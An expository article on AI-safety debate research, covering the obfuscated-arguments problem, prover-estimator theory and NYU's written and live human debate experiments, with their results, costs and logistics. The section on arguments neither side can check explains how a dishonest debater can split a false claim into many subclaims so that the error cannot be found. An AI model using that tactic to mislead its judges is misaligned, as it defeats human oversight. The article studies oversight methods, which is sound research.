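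The later version that Barnes and Christiano describe is simpler. When a debater asks a cross-examination question, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate up to the original statement and answers in the opponent's place. Nobody guesses who wrote what, so a losing team can't win by a lucky guess. Debaters have a reason to write clear notes because their partner relies on them. But an honest partner who misunderstands the notes will look inconsistent, and each side still needs a second trained person.

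### Arguments that neither side can check

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had rules for all these problems except obfuscated arguments, which had first come up in the debate about the two pipes. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a test in cryptography, which is the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The honest debater can use a test to prove that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain an error but that they don't know where.

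Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking a short proof is easier than factoring a huge number. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then splits each statement in the same way, which gives four statements, one of them false. After five steps there are 32 statements, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to pick one at random has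 a 1 in 32 chance of finding the error.

The judge can't treat a long argument as suspicious, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument and already had around 30 steps. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. The judge has to be this sure because the argument has so many steps. If 30 independent steps must all be right, the whole argument has a 29% chance of being right when each step has a 96% chance, and a 74% chance when each step has a 99% chance.

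More sessions would have given a better estimate of how often honest debaters lose, but they would not have helped those debaters find the error. Better scheduling would have reduced waiting time, but judges would still have seen one side say that there was probably an error somewhere and the other say that there probably wasn't. Checking every step would settle the matter, but debate was meant to avoid the need to check whole arguments. This problem may depend on the kind of question, since the NYU researchers later reported that obfuscation was not a significant problem in their debates about stories.

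Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors, which is a question for theory. The other was to find grounds for trusting what an AI system has learned from its training data even when it can't argue for it step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who has solved many physics problems and knows from experience that arguments about energy work better than arguments about forces. The opponent can claim the opposite experience, and the judge can't check either claim without going back over all the problems. Learning how to check this kind of knowledge in a model requires working with models and their training data, which debates between people can't replace. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that theory and machine-learning experiments were probably better than human debates for investigating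 the problem.

The strongest theoretical reply so far is a new set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One debater, the prover, splits the problem into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and gains only by being right. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false, which leaves the prover almost nothing to gain by challenging them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The first version of their theorem contained an error, which they have since corrected. However, an honest prover can count on winning only with a stable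 argument, meaning one that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't overturn. The honest physics arguments of 2020, in which one wrong step could undo the conclusion, would probably fail this condition.

Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improves on these rules for the same class of problems, but the new version still requires stability. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two small language models to play prover and estimator on QuALITY questions, but the models did not learn to argue truthfully. This is weak evidence against the rules, because each model had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

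## Written debates without a live exchange: the 2022 experiments

OpenAI's group kept changing its rules, so it never measured how often its judges reached the right answer. In 2022 researchers at NYU and Stony Brook University settled on a much simpler format and tested it on more than a thousand questions. Some people read QuALITY stories and wrote arguments about them, and other people judged those arguments later, so nobody had to be online at the same time.

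### One argument for each side

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether two opposing arguments help a person answer questions about a story they have no time to read. One writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, without responding to each other. Each argument was limited to 500 characters (about 85 words) and came with one to three verified quotes of up to 250 characters.

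One question was about what showed that Si, a retired space pilot, was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would see him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a line that says Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presents this as indifference to prestige. An opponent could have objected that wanting a better present doesn't show humility, but the format didn't allow objections.

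Parrish and colleagues recruited freelance writers on Upwork. They invited 26 of the 112 applicants to a trial, which consisted of a tutorial and ten arguments to write, and paid $36 to each of the 24 who finished it. Two researchers scored the arguments, and the best 14 writers went on to the main task. These writers earned $18 per story and wrote 11 to 15 arguments for each. They also earned a bonus each time a judge chose an answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story and brought the writers' pay to about $21 an hour after fees. The researchers released 2,944 of the arguments, which cover 1,472 questions about 112 stories.

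The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. OpenAI's group had worried that workers there rushed, and Parrish and colleagues took several precautions against this. They gave 400 experienced workers a short reading test and chose the judges from the 249 who scored above 90%. Each judgment paid 15 cents, plus 40 cents if it was correct, and a worker who was right 65% of the time made about $16.40 an hour. Roughly one task in ten was a check with an easy answer. Only 6.2% of workers failed enough of these checks to lose access, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the results.

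Judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. When they started the timer, they could see the entire story for 90 seconds, and they then had 30 more seconds to choose. Each question went to three judges in each of three conditions:

- **Story only:** the judge could skim or search the story.
- **Story and quotes:** the judge also saw the quotes that both writers had picked, and could click on one to see it in context.
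- **Story, quotes and arguments:** the judge saw everything the writers had produced.

This comes to about 13,000 judgments on the released questions alone.

Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotes but not the arguments. Parrish and colleagues group the results by how they had chosen each question's wrong answer. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was both a common mistake among hurried readers and the option that people who read the whole story considered the best distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments. In the two smaller groups of questions, adding the arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 71.2% and from 72.3% to 67.7%.

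Half of the released questions gives about 2,200 judgments per condition. If these judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the arguments would run from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The true interval is probably somewhat different because several judgments concern the same question, but a large benefit looks unlikely.

More time would probably not have helped the judges. The median judge who saw the arguments finished in 57 seconds. In pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the limit made almost no difference. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. Judges who used the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words.

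### Adding a rebuttal

For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, since neither original writer had answered the other. They received 32 applications on Upwork, gave 14 people a paid trial, and hired 10 of them according to the main text, or 12 according to the appendix. The base pay was again $18 per story. Writers also earned a bonus of 20 cents when they defended the correct answer and a judge chose it, and 75 cents when they defended a wrong answer and a judge either chose it or abstained. Base pay and bonuses together came to just over $20 an hour.

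The judges were freelancers too. Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, which were supposed to include a short persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit. They hired 32 people and, after a pilot, kept the 16 who had judged best. In the main experiment, these judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could read the whole story that the question was about. They judged each question once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In a comparison condition, they saw the quotes from both turns without the arguments.

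Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents, and a fully confident answer gained or lost 60 cents, with smaller amounts in between. A judge less than 60% sure did best by abstaining. But judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some disliked looking indecisive. So the researchers raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and changed the other amounts, so that abstaining paid better for a judge less than 75% sure.

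The table gives the percentage of judgments that were correct, wrong or abstentions.

| Payment scheme and stage | Quotes only: correct / wrong / abstained | Quotes and arguments: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, opening arguments | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 |
| Abstain below 60%, after rebuttals | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Abstain below 75%, opening arguments | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 |
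| Abstain below 75%, after rebuttals | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

Under the second scheme, judges who had read the rebuttals were right in 83% of the cases where they gave an answer, the same rate as judges who had seen only quotes. Under the first scheme, the figures were 78% with arguments and 81% without. Parrish and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. Leaving out abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the rebuttals or the payment scheme on accuracy.

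The table shows no sign of a gain, but this result is less precise than the one-turn result. The degrees of freedom in a related test imply that it compared only 13 judges, so a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

Weak writing doesn't seem to be the cause. Four of the researchers read four of the stories and rated every argument about them from 1 to 10, with higher scores for arguments that left less room for improvement. All four types of argument averaged above 7. The researchers also judged that 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side. However, they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, so both answers could be defended. This makes it harder for any debate to identify the "correct" one.

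### What writing in advance saves and gives up

Preparing arguments beforehand makes them cheap. At the rates in the one-turn study, an argument cost about $1.80 and a judgment about 44 cents, so a question with two arguments and three judgments cost about $5, not counting recruitment or platform charges. A writer read a story once and wrote around 14 arguments about it in roughly an hour. Because the arguments were already written, no debaters were left waiting if a judge dropped out.

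The arguments can also be reused. The two-turn study started from existing arguments, and anyone can show the released ones to new judges under different conditions. Researchers can give one group the quotes and another the same quotes with arguments, while keeping everything else the same. This is harder in a live debate because each speech depends on what came before. Showing several judges the same material also helps to distinguish a misleading argument from one judge's mistake.

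The drawback is that nobody can respond to what the judge is thinking. One of the two-turn debates is about what an alien ship wants. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer says in the rebuttal that the masters are probably bounty hunters, judging from "context clues". A judge in a live debate could have asked which clues, but this judge could only search the story, and the opponent had no further turn.

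Michael and colleagues report that the NYU researchers had related problems when they piloted live debates with a silent judge. The debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They weren't always sure whether they had answered a point, and could be drawn into arguing about it again. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. Many debates ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was. These observations aren't backed by accuracy figures, but they suggest that a judge's questions help the debaters as well as the judge.

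Writing in advance also gives writers less reason to avoid exaggerating. The first group of writers did not have to defend their arguments, and the second group knew that nobody would answer their rebuttals, so only the judge could catch an exaggeration in them.

### Why the arguments did not help

In NYU's live debates of 2023, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why the earlier experiments had found no benefit: the debates had a fixed length, judges couldn't ask questions, and judges could skim the story. The live debates differed from the written ones in all three ways, and also in their debaters, judges and selection of questions, so comparing them can't show which reason matters.

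Access to the story seems the most likely explanation. In the one-turn study, judges given only the story and 90 seconds were already right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on the group of questions. NYU's live judges, who couldn't open the story, usually started close to 50–50. Michael and colleagues give the limit as 90 seconds for both written studies, but in the two-turn study it was five minutes per judgment. The longer limit strengthens their explanation, because those judges had even less reason to depend on the arguments.

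It is also the easiest explanation to test, because researchers could show the same arguments and quotes to new judges without the story. The two-turn pilot came close to this. Judges gave their first two answers from the quotes, with or without the arguments, and saw the story only before the third. Parrish and colleagues say they used this pilot to select judges and set the time limit. A full test on the 1,472 released questions, with three judges in each of two conditions, would take 8,832 judgments and cost about $3,900 at the one-turn rates. Later researchers have often hidden the story from the start. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, the judge is a language model that sees only the transcript.

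Some evidence already weighs against the explanation that judges needed to ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports an experiment in which AI debaters argued for three rounds before human judges who couldn't open the story. The judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Debate also beat consultancy in both versions, so a lack of questions can't be enough to make debate useless. But human debaters may need a judge's guidance more than those AI debaters did, as the NYU pilots suggest. To find out, researchers would have to run live human debates with the story hidden and the number of rounds fixed, and let only half of the judges speak.

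The same experiment with AI debaters suggests that fixed length is not the whole explanation, since its debates always ended after three rounds. The two-turn study is weak evidence on this point. One rebuttal did not help judges who had the story, but the original writers had chosen their claims without expecting a rebuttal. The threat that Michael and colleagues have in mind works before anyone replies, by discouraging debaters from making claims they would have to defend.

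This threat is hard to separate from judge interaction, because the judge decided whether to continue the live debates. Researchers could instead let a random draw decide. They would tell some debaters that they had only one speech, and others that after each round there was, say, a 63% chance of another, which would average 2.7 rounds, as in NYU's human debates. New judges would then see only the opening speeches from both groups. If the threat makes debaters more truthful, judges should do better with the openings from debates that might have continued. The judging could still happen later, but the debaters would have to be available for further rounds.

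The studies also differ in what they compared debate with, which Michael and colleagues don't list among the three differences. They compared it with consultancy, where the judge may never see the evidence against the expert's answer. In the written studies, judges who saw quotes without arguments still had evidence chosen by writers on both sides, which is one of the main benefits of a debate. In the largest group of questions in the one-turn study, judges with quotes and arguments did 3.7 percentage points better than judges with only the story, and the quotes alone account for that gain. The null results are therefore evidence that written arguments add little to opposing quotes when the judge can search the story, but not evidence about whether two opposing writers are better than one. Parrish and colleagues could have tested that with their existing material by showing some judges only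 one argument and its quotes.

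## NYU's debates: recruiting debaters and scheduling sessions

For their live debates, Michael and colleagues had to recruit people who could argue well for either answer, keep them for several months, and get three of them to take turns on one question before the judge learned anything about the story from someone else. The written debates of 2022 had not required two people to take part at the same time.

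### The participants

Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team who had competed for at least a year. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively for at least a year. The other was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. All 19 were NYU employees during the study.

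Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could get. Irving and Askell had warned that honesty might win only because the dishonest debaters lacked practice, and competitive debaters are used to defending a side they did not choose. The group also chose them because they were easy to hire and excited about the work. Bowman said in his talk that competitive debate isn't quite the same activity as the experiment's debates, and that the group could easily have hired law students studying litigation instead.

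The debate team let the researchers advertise to its members and recruit from them. Julian Michael and Salsabila Mahdi recruited and managed the debaters, with help from David Rein. Most of the selection and training had already happened on the debate team, so recruitment was a much shorter process than it was for Parrish and colleagues, who went through 112 applications to find 14 writers for their one-turn study.

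A debate team is small, which limits how many debaters a study can recruit from it. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this and other studies, the speaker says the group hired "half of the NYU debate team". If that is literally true, the team had about 24 members, and a study twice as large would have needed all of them.

All the paper's authors except Bowman debated and judged. These six knew what the study was testing, and a judge who expects debate to work better might unintentionally question a consultant less patiently. The researchers hid participants' identities from each other until everyone in a session had filled in a feedback form. This gives some protection against favouritism but none against the effect of a judge's expectations. Hiding names also works less well in a group of 19, where people come to recognise each other's writing. The form asked participants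 whether they could guess who else had been in the session.

### Hourly pay and three leaderboards

NYU paid the participants by the hour, whatever their scores. To motivate them, the researchers kept separate leaderboards for judges, debaters defending correct answers and debaters defending wrong answers. Bowman described the incentives as "cookies and praise".

A judge's score for a session was

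log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times they had asked for another round. Leaving the turn penalty aside, a judge who stays at 50–50 scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure scores about −0.01 if they are right and −6.6 if they are wrong. Compared with staying at 50–50, one such mistake therefore cancels out the gain from nearly six correct verdicts given with the same confidence. Judges do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe.

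A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for extra rounds, since a debater who expected to lose might then have argued badly on purpose to end the debate sooner.

The leaderboards used average scores, so nobody could move up by rushing through many sessions. The judges Parrish and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk earned more per hour the faster they worked, while NYU's judges could spend as long as they liked on a speech without losing money. The drawback was that nobody at NYU had a financial reason to work quickly, and some participants worked much faster than others.

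The scores rewarded debaters for convincing the judge, and the researchers never told them which strategies they could use. In at least one debate, about the story "Stalemate in Space", the debater with the correct answer lied about the plot. The opponent pointed out the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Lying was a bad decision, but the incentives allowed it, and a study of debate needs to be able to observe this kind of behaviour.

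### Pilots

The researchers ran pilots in the autumn of 2022. They first played all the roles themselves, to see how well the setup worked and which limits were reasonable, and then recruited members of the debate team for full trials. The pilots persuaded them to let judges speak, and they settled several other rules in the same way:

- **Length.** A speech could have up to 750 characters (about 125 words), of which up to 250 could be quotes. Debaters didn't always use the space when the limits were higher, and sometimes couldn't fit in a coherent argument when they were lower.
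- **Opening statements.** Both debaters write these at the same time. Otherwise, whoever went first would frame the question, and a dishonest debater who went second could build a story around what the honest debater had already said.
- **Later speeches.** From the second round on, the debaters write one after the other, which keeps the argument on one thread and makes it easier for the judge to follow.
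- **Turn penalty.** The researchers chose 0.05 by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If that confidence is accurate, the judge's expected score is about −0.47, and at 92% it would be about −0.40. Another round is therefore worth its cost if it makes the judge only two percentage points surer.

The rule for later speeches adds waiting time. A three-round debate requires eight handoffs between participants, compared with six if the debaters wrote every speech simultaneously. The researchers accepted the extra waiting because the rule made the debates easier to judge.

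Michael and colleagues also mention consultancies and AI debaters when describing the internal pilots, but they date the consultancy baseline to June 2023 and the AI debaters to July. Either rough versions of both existed earlier, or the group was still piloting some parts of the study while it collected data for other parts.

### Seven months of sessions

Data collection ran from February to August 2023. The group began with debates between people, developed the consultancy baseline in June and added GPT-4 as a debater and consultant in July. The last column of the table shows how many places people had to fill (sessions multiplied by people per session).

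| Type of session | Available from | Sessions | People per session | Places to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | February | 154 | 3 | 462 |
| Human consultancy | June | 96 | 2 | 192 |
| AI debate | July | 87 | 1 | 87 |
| AI consultancy | July | 76 | 1 | 76 |
| All | | 413 | | 817 |

This averages 59 sessions a month, but the pace changed a lot. If the start dates are right, all 259 sessions of the three newer types took place between June and August, or about 86 a month, not counting any human debates held in that period. The group held 22 human debates a month if it spread the 154 over all seven months, or 39 a month if it finished them by the end of May.

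The pace increased partly because the newer sessions needed fewer people. Human debates were 37% of the sessions but took up 57% of the places. The 19 participants averaged 43 places each, about 22 of them as judge. The actual shares must have been uneven, because the group hired different people in the spring and summer as their availability changed, and some had personal obligations near the start or end of the period. All 19 were probably never available at once.

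The staggered start also makes the comparison between debate and consultancy less clean. By June, participants who had joined in February had spent four months learning to debate and judge debates, and they brought that experience to the consultancies. It may have helped them as judges, by making them wary of tidy stories, but it may equally have helped them mislead judges as dishonest consultants. A fixed design would have mixed debates and consultancies from the first day. Michael and colleagues explain that they were trying to collect as much data as possible with limited engineering capacity and annotator availability, and had not foreseen everything they would need.

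They also report that the project took "nearly a full year" from the first pilots to the final results, because the design, engineering and logistics were complex. Few papers of this kind say how long the work took. Part of the engineering was building the group's own website, where participants read the stories, took their turns and saw which quotes were genuine. Michael led its development and Mahdi assisted, with help from Jess Smith and Joseph Miller. Michael also worked on the experimental design, managed the debaters, debated, judged and analysed the data, so some of the work may have had to wait until one of a few people was free.

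### Choosing the questions

The researchers took their questions from the hard half of QuALITY and kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. There were three such readers for 59% of the questions and five for the rest. The researchers also restricted their results to questions that these readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, since one quote might settle the others immediately. They used the wrong answer that most readers had picked as the best distractor.

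NYU's debates used only science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books and magazines. The stories date from the mid-20th century and average 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%.

The filters couldn't remove every faulty question. One debate was about the specialties of the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor in a story called "Rx". The two answer choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", but in the story the doctors represent medicine and surgery. One debater first pointed out that neither answer was right, then tried to work out what the question writer had been thinking. The judge, who called themselves "deeply confused", gave a final probability of 60% to "Unknown", the official answer.

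A session on a question whose official answer is doubtful or wrong takes up three people and shows very little about debate. After each session, the debaters rated the official answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). They gave it a 3, meaning that both answers were equally defensible, 10% of the time, and a 1 or a 2 another 3% of the time. So about one debate in eight was on a question that somebody who knew the story considered doubtful or wrong. The researchers could have asked two people to check each question beforehand, but each check would have required reading the whole story, and whoever did it could no longer have judged debates about that story.

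### Sharing the reading

Reading a story takes a debater 20 to 45 minutes. To reduce the total reading time, Michael and colleagues chose a few participants, usually two or three, to read each story and debate all the questions on it. The other participants each judged one question.

If the group wants three debates on a story and uses a new pair of debaters for each, six people must read the story, which takes a combined 2 to 4½ hours. If the same two people debate all three questions, the total reading time is 40 to 90 minutes. If three people take turns debating, it is 1 to 2¼ hours.

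Sharing readers also leaves more people free to judge, which may matter more. Readers can't judge, so using a new pair for every debate takes up three people each time, and a group of 19 could hold only six debates on a story. Sharing two readers leaves 17 people to judge, and sharing three leaves 16.

Having a third person read a story requires one more reading and leaves one fewer judge, but it lets debates on that story continue when one reader is ill or has exams. It also allows three different pairings, whereas two readers would have to face each other in every debate.

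The saving over the whole study can be estimated from the averages Michael and colleagues report, which are 2.87 human debates per story and 1.45 per question. The analysis that gives these averages counts 155 debates instead of 154, which implies 54 stories and 107 questions. A new pair of debaters for every debate would have needed 310 readings, while two or three readers per story need between 108 and 162. The difference is at least 148 readings, or about 50 hours at 20 minutes each, and could be as much as 150 hours if most stories had two readers and took 45 minutes to read. This estimate excludes the consultancies, which could also use the same readers.

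The group tried to find enough questions on each story for all the non-readers to judge, but it held an average of only 2.87 human debates per story, far fewer than the 16 or 17 possible judges. Even a story that appeared in all four types of session would have had only about eight sessions on average. The strict question filters are a likely reason, since the debates used only about two different questions per story. The changing set of participants is another likely reason.

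The researchers held several debates on some questions, originally to see how much the outcome varied for the same question. This also gave them more sessions from each reading. But if the same two people debate a question again, they have already heard each other's arguments and know which quotes worked, so the second judge sees a more rehearsed debate. A debater who misunderstands the story may also repeat the mistake in every debate about it. The sessions on one story are therefore not fully independent.

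The group used the same question, about why a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War" sold weapons to some Cubans, in a human debate, a human consultancy, an AI debate and an AI consultancy, each with a different judge.

### Near-synchronous sessions

Participants could log in whenever they liked to read a story or take a turn. The researchers also asked the debaters to work at set times each week, so that people would often be online together and could answer each other within minutes. This near-synchronous schedule limited the delays that a fully open one would have allowed, without requiring three people to be free for the same hour or more, as a fully live one would have.

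This arrangement suits people who have several sessions open. A debater waiting for a judge can write a speech in another debate or start on a new story, so the wait doesn't have to use up paid time. It still delays the result, and a judge who comes back after a break has to reread the debate or rely on memory.

Some debates took days to finish. The human debate about "The Cool War" had only three rounds, but the judge apologizes in their second response for a mistake made "last week", so at least several days had passed between two of the judge's turns.

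A debate about "The Princess and the Physicist", one of five human debates that Michael and colleagues picked at random to print in full, shows how a delay can damage a session. In the second round, one of the debaters said that the researchers had reassigned the debate to them, and made a short argument with one quote. The opponent, who was defending the wrong answer, made no argument and only asked the judge for a vote as a kindness. The judge then ended the debate, complaining that it "has taken too long" and that the opponent's emojis were annoying, and gave 99% to the correct answer. A replacement debater has to have read the story, so it helps to have a third person who has read it.

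The study counts this as a success for debate, and the judge had some grounds for the verdict, since the first round had already favoured the correct answer. But the judge's confidence rose from 75% to 99% in a round where one side had stopped trying and everybody seems to have wanted to finish. If many debates ended like this, the accuracy figures would partly measure people's patience. We can't tell how common it was from one case in a random sample of five.

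Waiting may also help explain why judges often stopped too early. The researchers calculated that the turn penalty was small enough to make most further rounds worthwhile. They suggest that their calculation left out the time and effort of judging another round. In a near-synchronous debate, that effort includes returning later, perhaps on another day, to a story the judge only half remembers.

Consultancies involve only two people but were not necessarily quicker to complete than debates, because they tended to run for more rounds, and each extra round was another chance for someone to be away. The average human debate had 2.7 rounds and changed hands about seven times, while the average human consultancy had 4.0 rounds and changed hands eight times. The consultancy on "The Cool War" ran to 11 rounds and changed hands 22 times, compared with eight times for the debate on the same question.

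### Feedback after each session and in groups

When a judge ended a session, everyone in it saw the correct answer and filled in a form. The form had 19 items; judges were given 15 of them and debaters 14. For some items, participants gave a score from 1 to 5, such as for how well each debater had used the evidence in the story or how sound the judge's reasoning had been. For others, they wrote comments, including why they thought they had won or lost and whether anything about the interface had made the work harder. The study had 817 places to fill across its sessions, so it would have produced about that many forms, which would have taken about 68 hours to complete at five minutes each.

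Michael and colleagues told judges the answers as the experiment went along because they wanted the participants to improve. They would not have done this if they had wanted to measure untrained judges. They hoped to get as close as possible to the game's equilibrium, the point at which no player can do better by changing strategy, in the limited number of sessions they could run. The results therefore come from people with months of practice and immediate feedback, who are more like the trained judges that Irving and Askell had in mind than like members of the public.

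The researchers also held regular group sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. They could discuss a story only after every debate on it had finished, because a careless remark might reveal the plot to someone still judging it, so one slow debate could delay discussion of all the others on that story. For example, if a story has eight sessions and each has an independent 10% chance of stalling, there is a 57% chance that at least one stalls. Individual feedback came immediately, but the group might discuss a debate long after its participants had forgotten the details.

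By the time these meetings became regular, the participants already had a lot of experience with human debates, so most of the discussion was about consultancies and AI debaters. The advice for judging a consultancy included:

- Ask for a great deal of evidence, since nobody else will provide any for the other answer.
- Ask the consultant to extend particular quotes, giving the position in the text, or pick places at random that the consultant has not mentioned.
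- Ask for one long quote from the beginning of the story and another from the end.
- Tell the consultant how the other answer might be true. An honest or a dishonest consultant will then look harder for evidence against it, and a lie is more likely to come out.
- Do not trust a consultant just because they answer your questions.

The group also discussed how a dishonest consultant could respond when a judge asks for evidence for the other answer. The consultant could say that the story contains none, or appear to cooperate to avoid making the judge suspicious. Both sides learned to hide their frustration.

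Good questions did not always lead the judge to the right answer. In the consultancy on "The Cool War", the judge asked what a debater on the other side would say, then requested the first 500 characters of the story, and then the last 500. The consultant supplied passages each time and admitted that the story was confusing, but insisted that one line made the spy's motive explicit. The judge ended up assigning the wrong answer a 60% probability and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence. In a consultancy on "Muck Man", a judge who kept asking the consultant to fill in the gaps between quotes eventually found a sentence that supported the other answer, and chose that answer, which was correct. Michael and colleagues describe that outcome as atypical.

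These meetings probably made everybody better at the task, but they also changed the task while the group was measuring it. The judge and consultant in a June consultancy had received different amounts of coaching from those in an August one.

### Hours and wages

In their paper, Michael and colleagues do not report the hourly wage, the total paid hours, how long turns took or how far apart they were. They thank Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation for funding, and OpenAI for GPT-4 credits, but do not say how much of the money went to participants.

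They have released their website's code and a dataset of the sessions. NYU's archive also holds the dataset as a 19.41 MB file, listed under Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023). If the records include the time of each turn, other researchers could measure how long debates sat idle, but they would still need to separate the time people spent writing from the time they spent away.

The paid hours can be roughly estimated from Bowman's remark that the students came in "several hours a week for several months". If the 13 participants from outside the research team worked 3 to 5 hours a week for 13 to 22 weeks, they put in about 500 to 1,400 hours, including reading, forms and meetings, or 1.2 to 3.4 hours for each of the 413 sessions. At $20 an hour, close to what Parrish and colleagues paid their writers, the total would be $10,000 to $28,000, or about $24 to $68 a session, compared with about $5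 a question in the written debates of 2022.

The estimate leaves out the six researchers, who took some of the same roles and also built the website, chose the questions, assigned the readers and ran the meetings. In his slides, Bowman called the project "a fairly intensive many-month effort", and the researchers' time may well have cost more than the debaters' wages.

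## What the NYU debates found and how much judge effort they took

NYU's judges found the correct answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds to do so in a debate. Michael and colleagues report these results for the human sessions:

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
| Rounds per session | 2.7 | 4.0 |
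| Characters of argument per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| New characters quoted from the story per round | 362 | 402 |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 |

If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The evidence that debates are shorter is much stronger (p < 0.0001). The information figures measure how far the judge's probability for the correct answer rose during the session. A judge who goes from 50% to 100% gains one bit.

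### What the judge's score rewards

NYU's scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t for a final probability p on the correct answer and t extra rounds, rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. Suppose Carla thinks that Ana's answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If she reports a probability r for it, her expected score before the turn penalty is

0.7 × log₂(r) + 0.3 × log₂(1 − r)

This is highest where 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), which gives r = 0.7. Her honest report scores −0.88 on average. If she exaggerates and reports 95%, she averages −1.35, worse than the −1 she would get by staying at 50–50. Michael and colleagues prove that honest reporting gives the best expected score for any belief. The expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they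 match. The turn penalty doesn't change this, because it depends only on the number of rounds.

The penalty affects when a judge should stop. The researchers set it so that a calibrated judge who went from 90% to 92% sure would gain enough expected score (0.067) to offset the penalty for a round.

This calculation overstates the value of another round, because a calibrated judge can't count on becoming surer. If Carla knew that the next round would take her from 90% to 92%, she should already be at 92%. The round could move her either way. If it is equally likely to take her up to 98% or down to 82%, her expected score improves by 0.058, which just covers the penalty. If it can move her only 7 points in either direction, she should stop. At 50%, the round would have to be able to move her more than 13 points to be worth the penalty.

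A judge who makes no progress can therefore lose a lot of points by continuing. In the 11-round consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge was at 50–50 after eight of the rounds, ended with 40% on the correct answer, and scored −1.82 after a 0.5-point penalty for the ten extra rounds. The judge would have scored −1 by giving up at the start.

The average consultancy also scored below −1. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the turn penalty, but that penalty lowers the score by at most 0.20 over four rounds, so the average would still have been about −1.04 without it. The rest of the loss comes from confident mistakes. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence would average −0.83 before the penalty. Debate judges lost less from confident mistakes, but they too would have scored better with less extreme probabilities.

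### Confidence and accuracy

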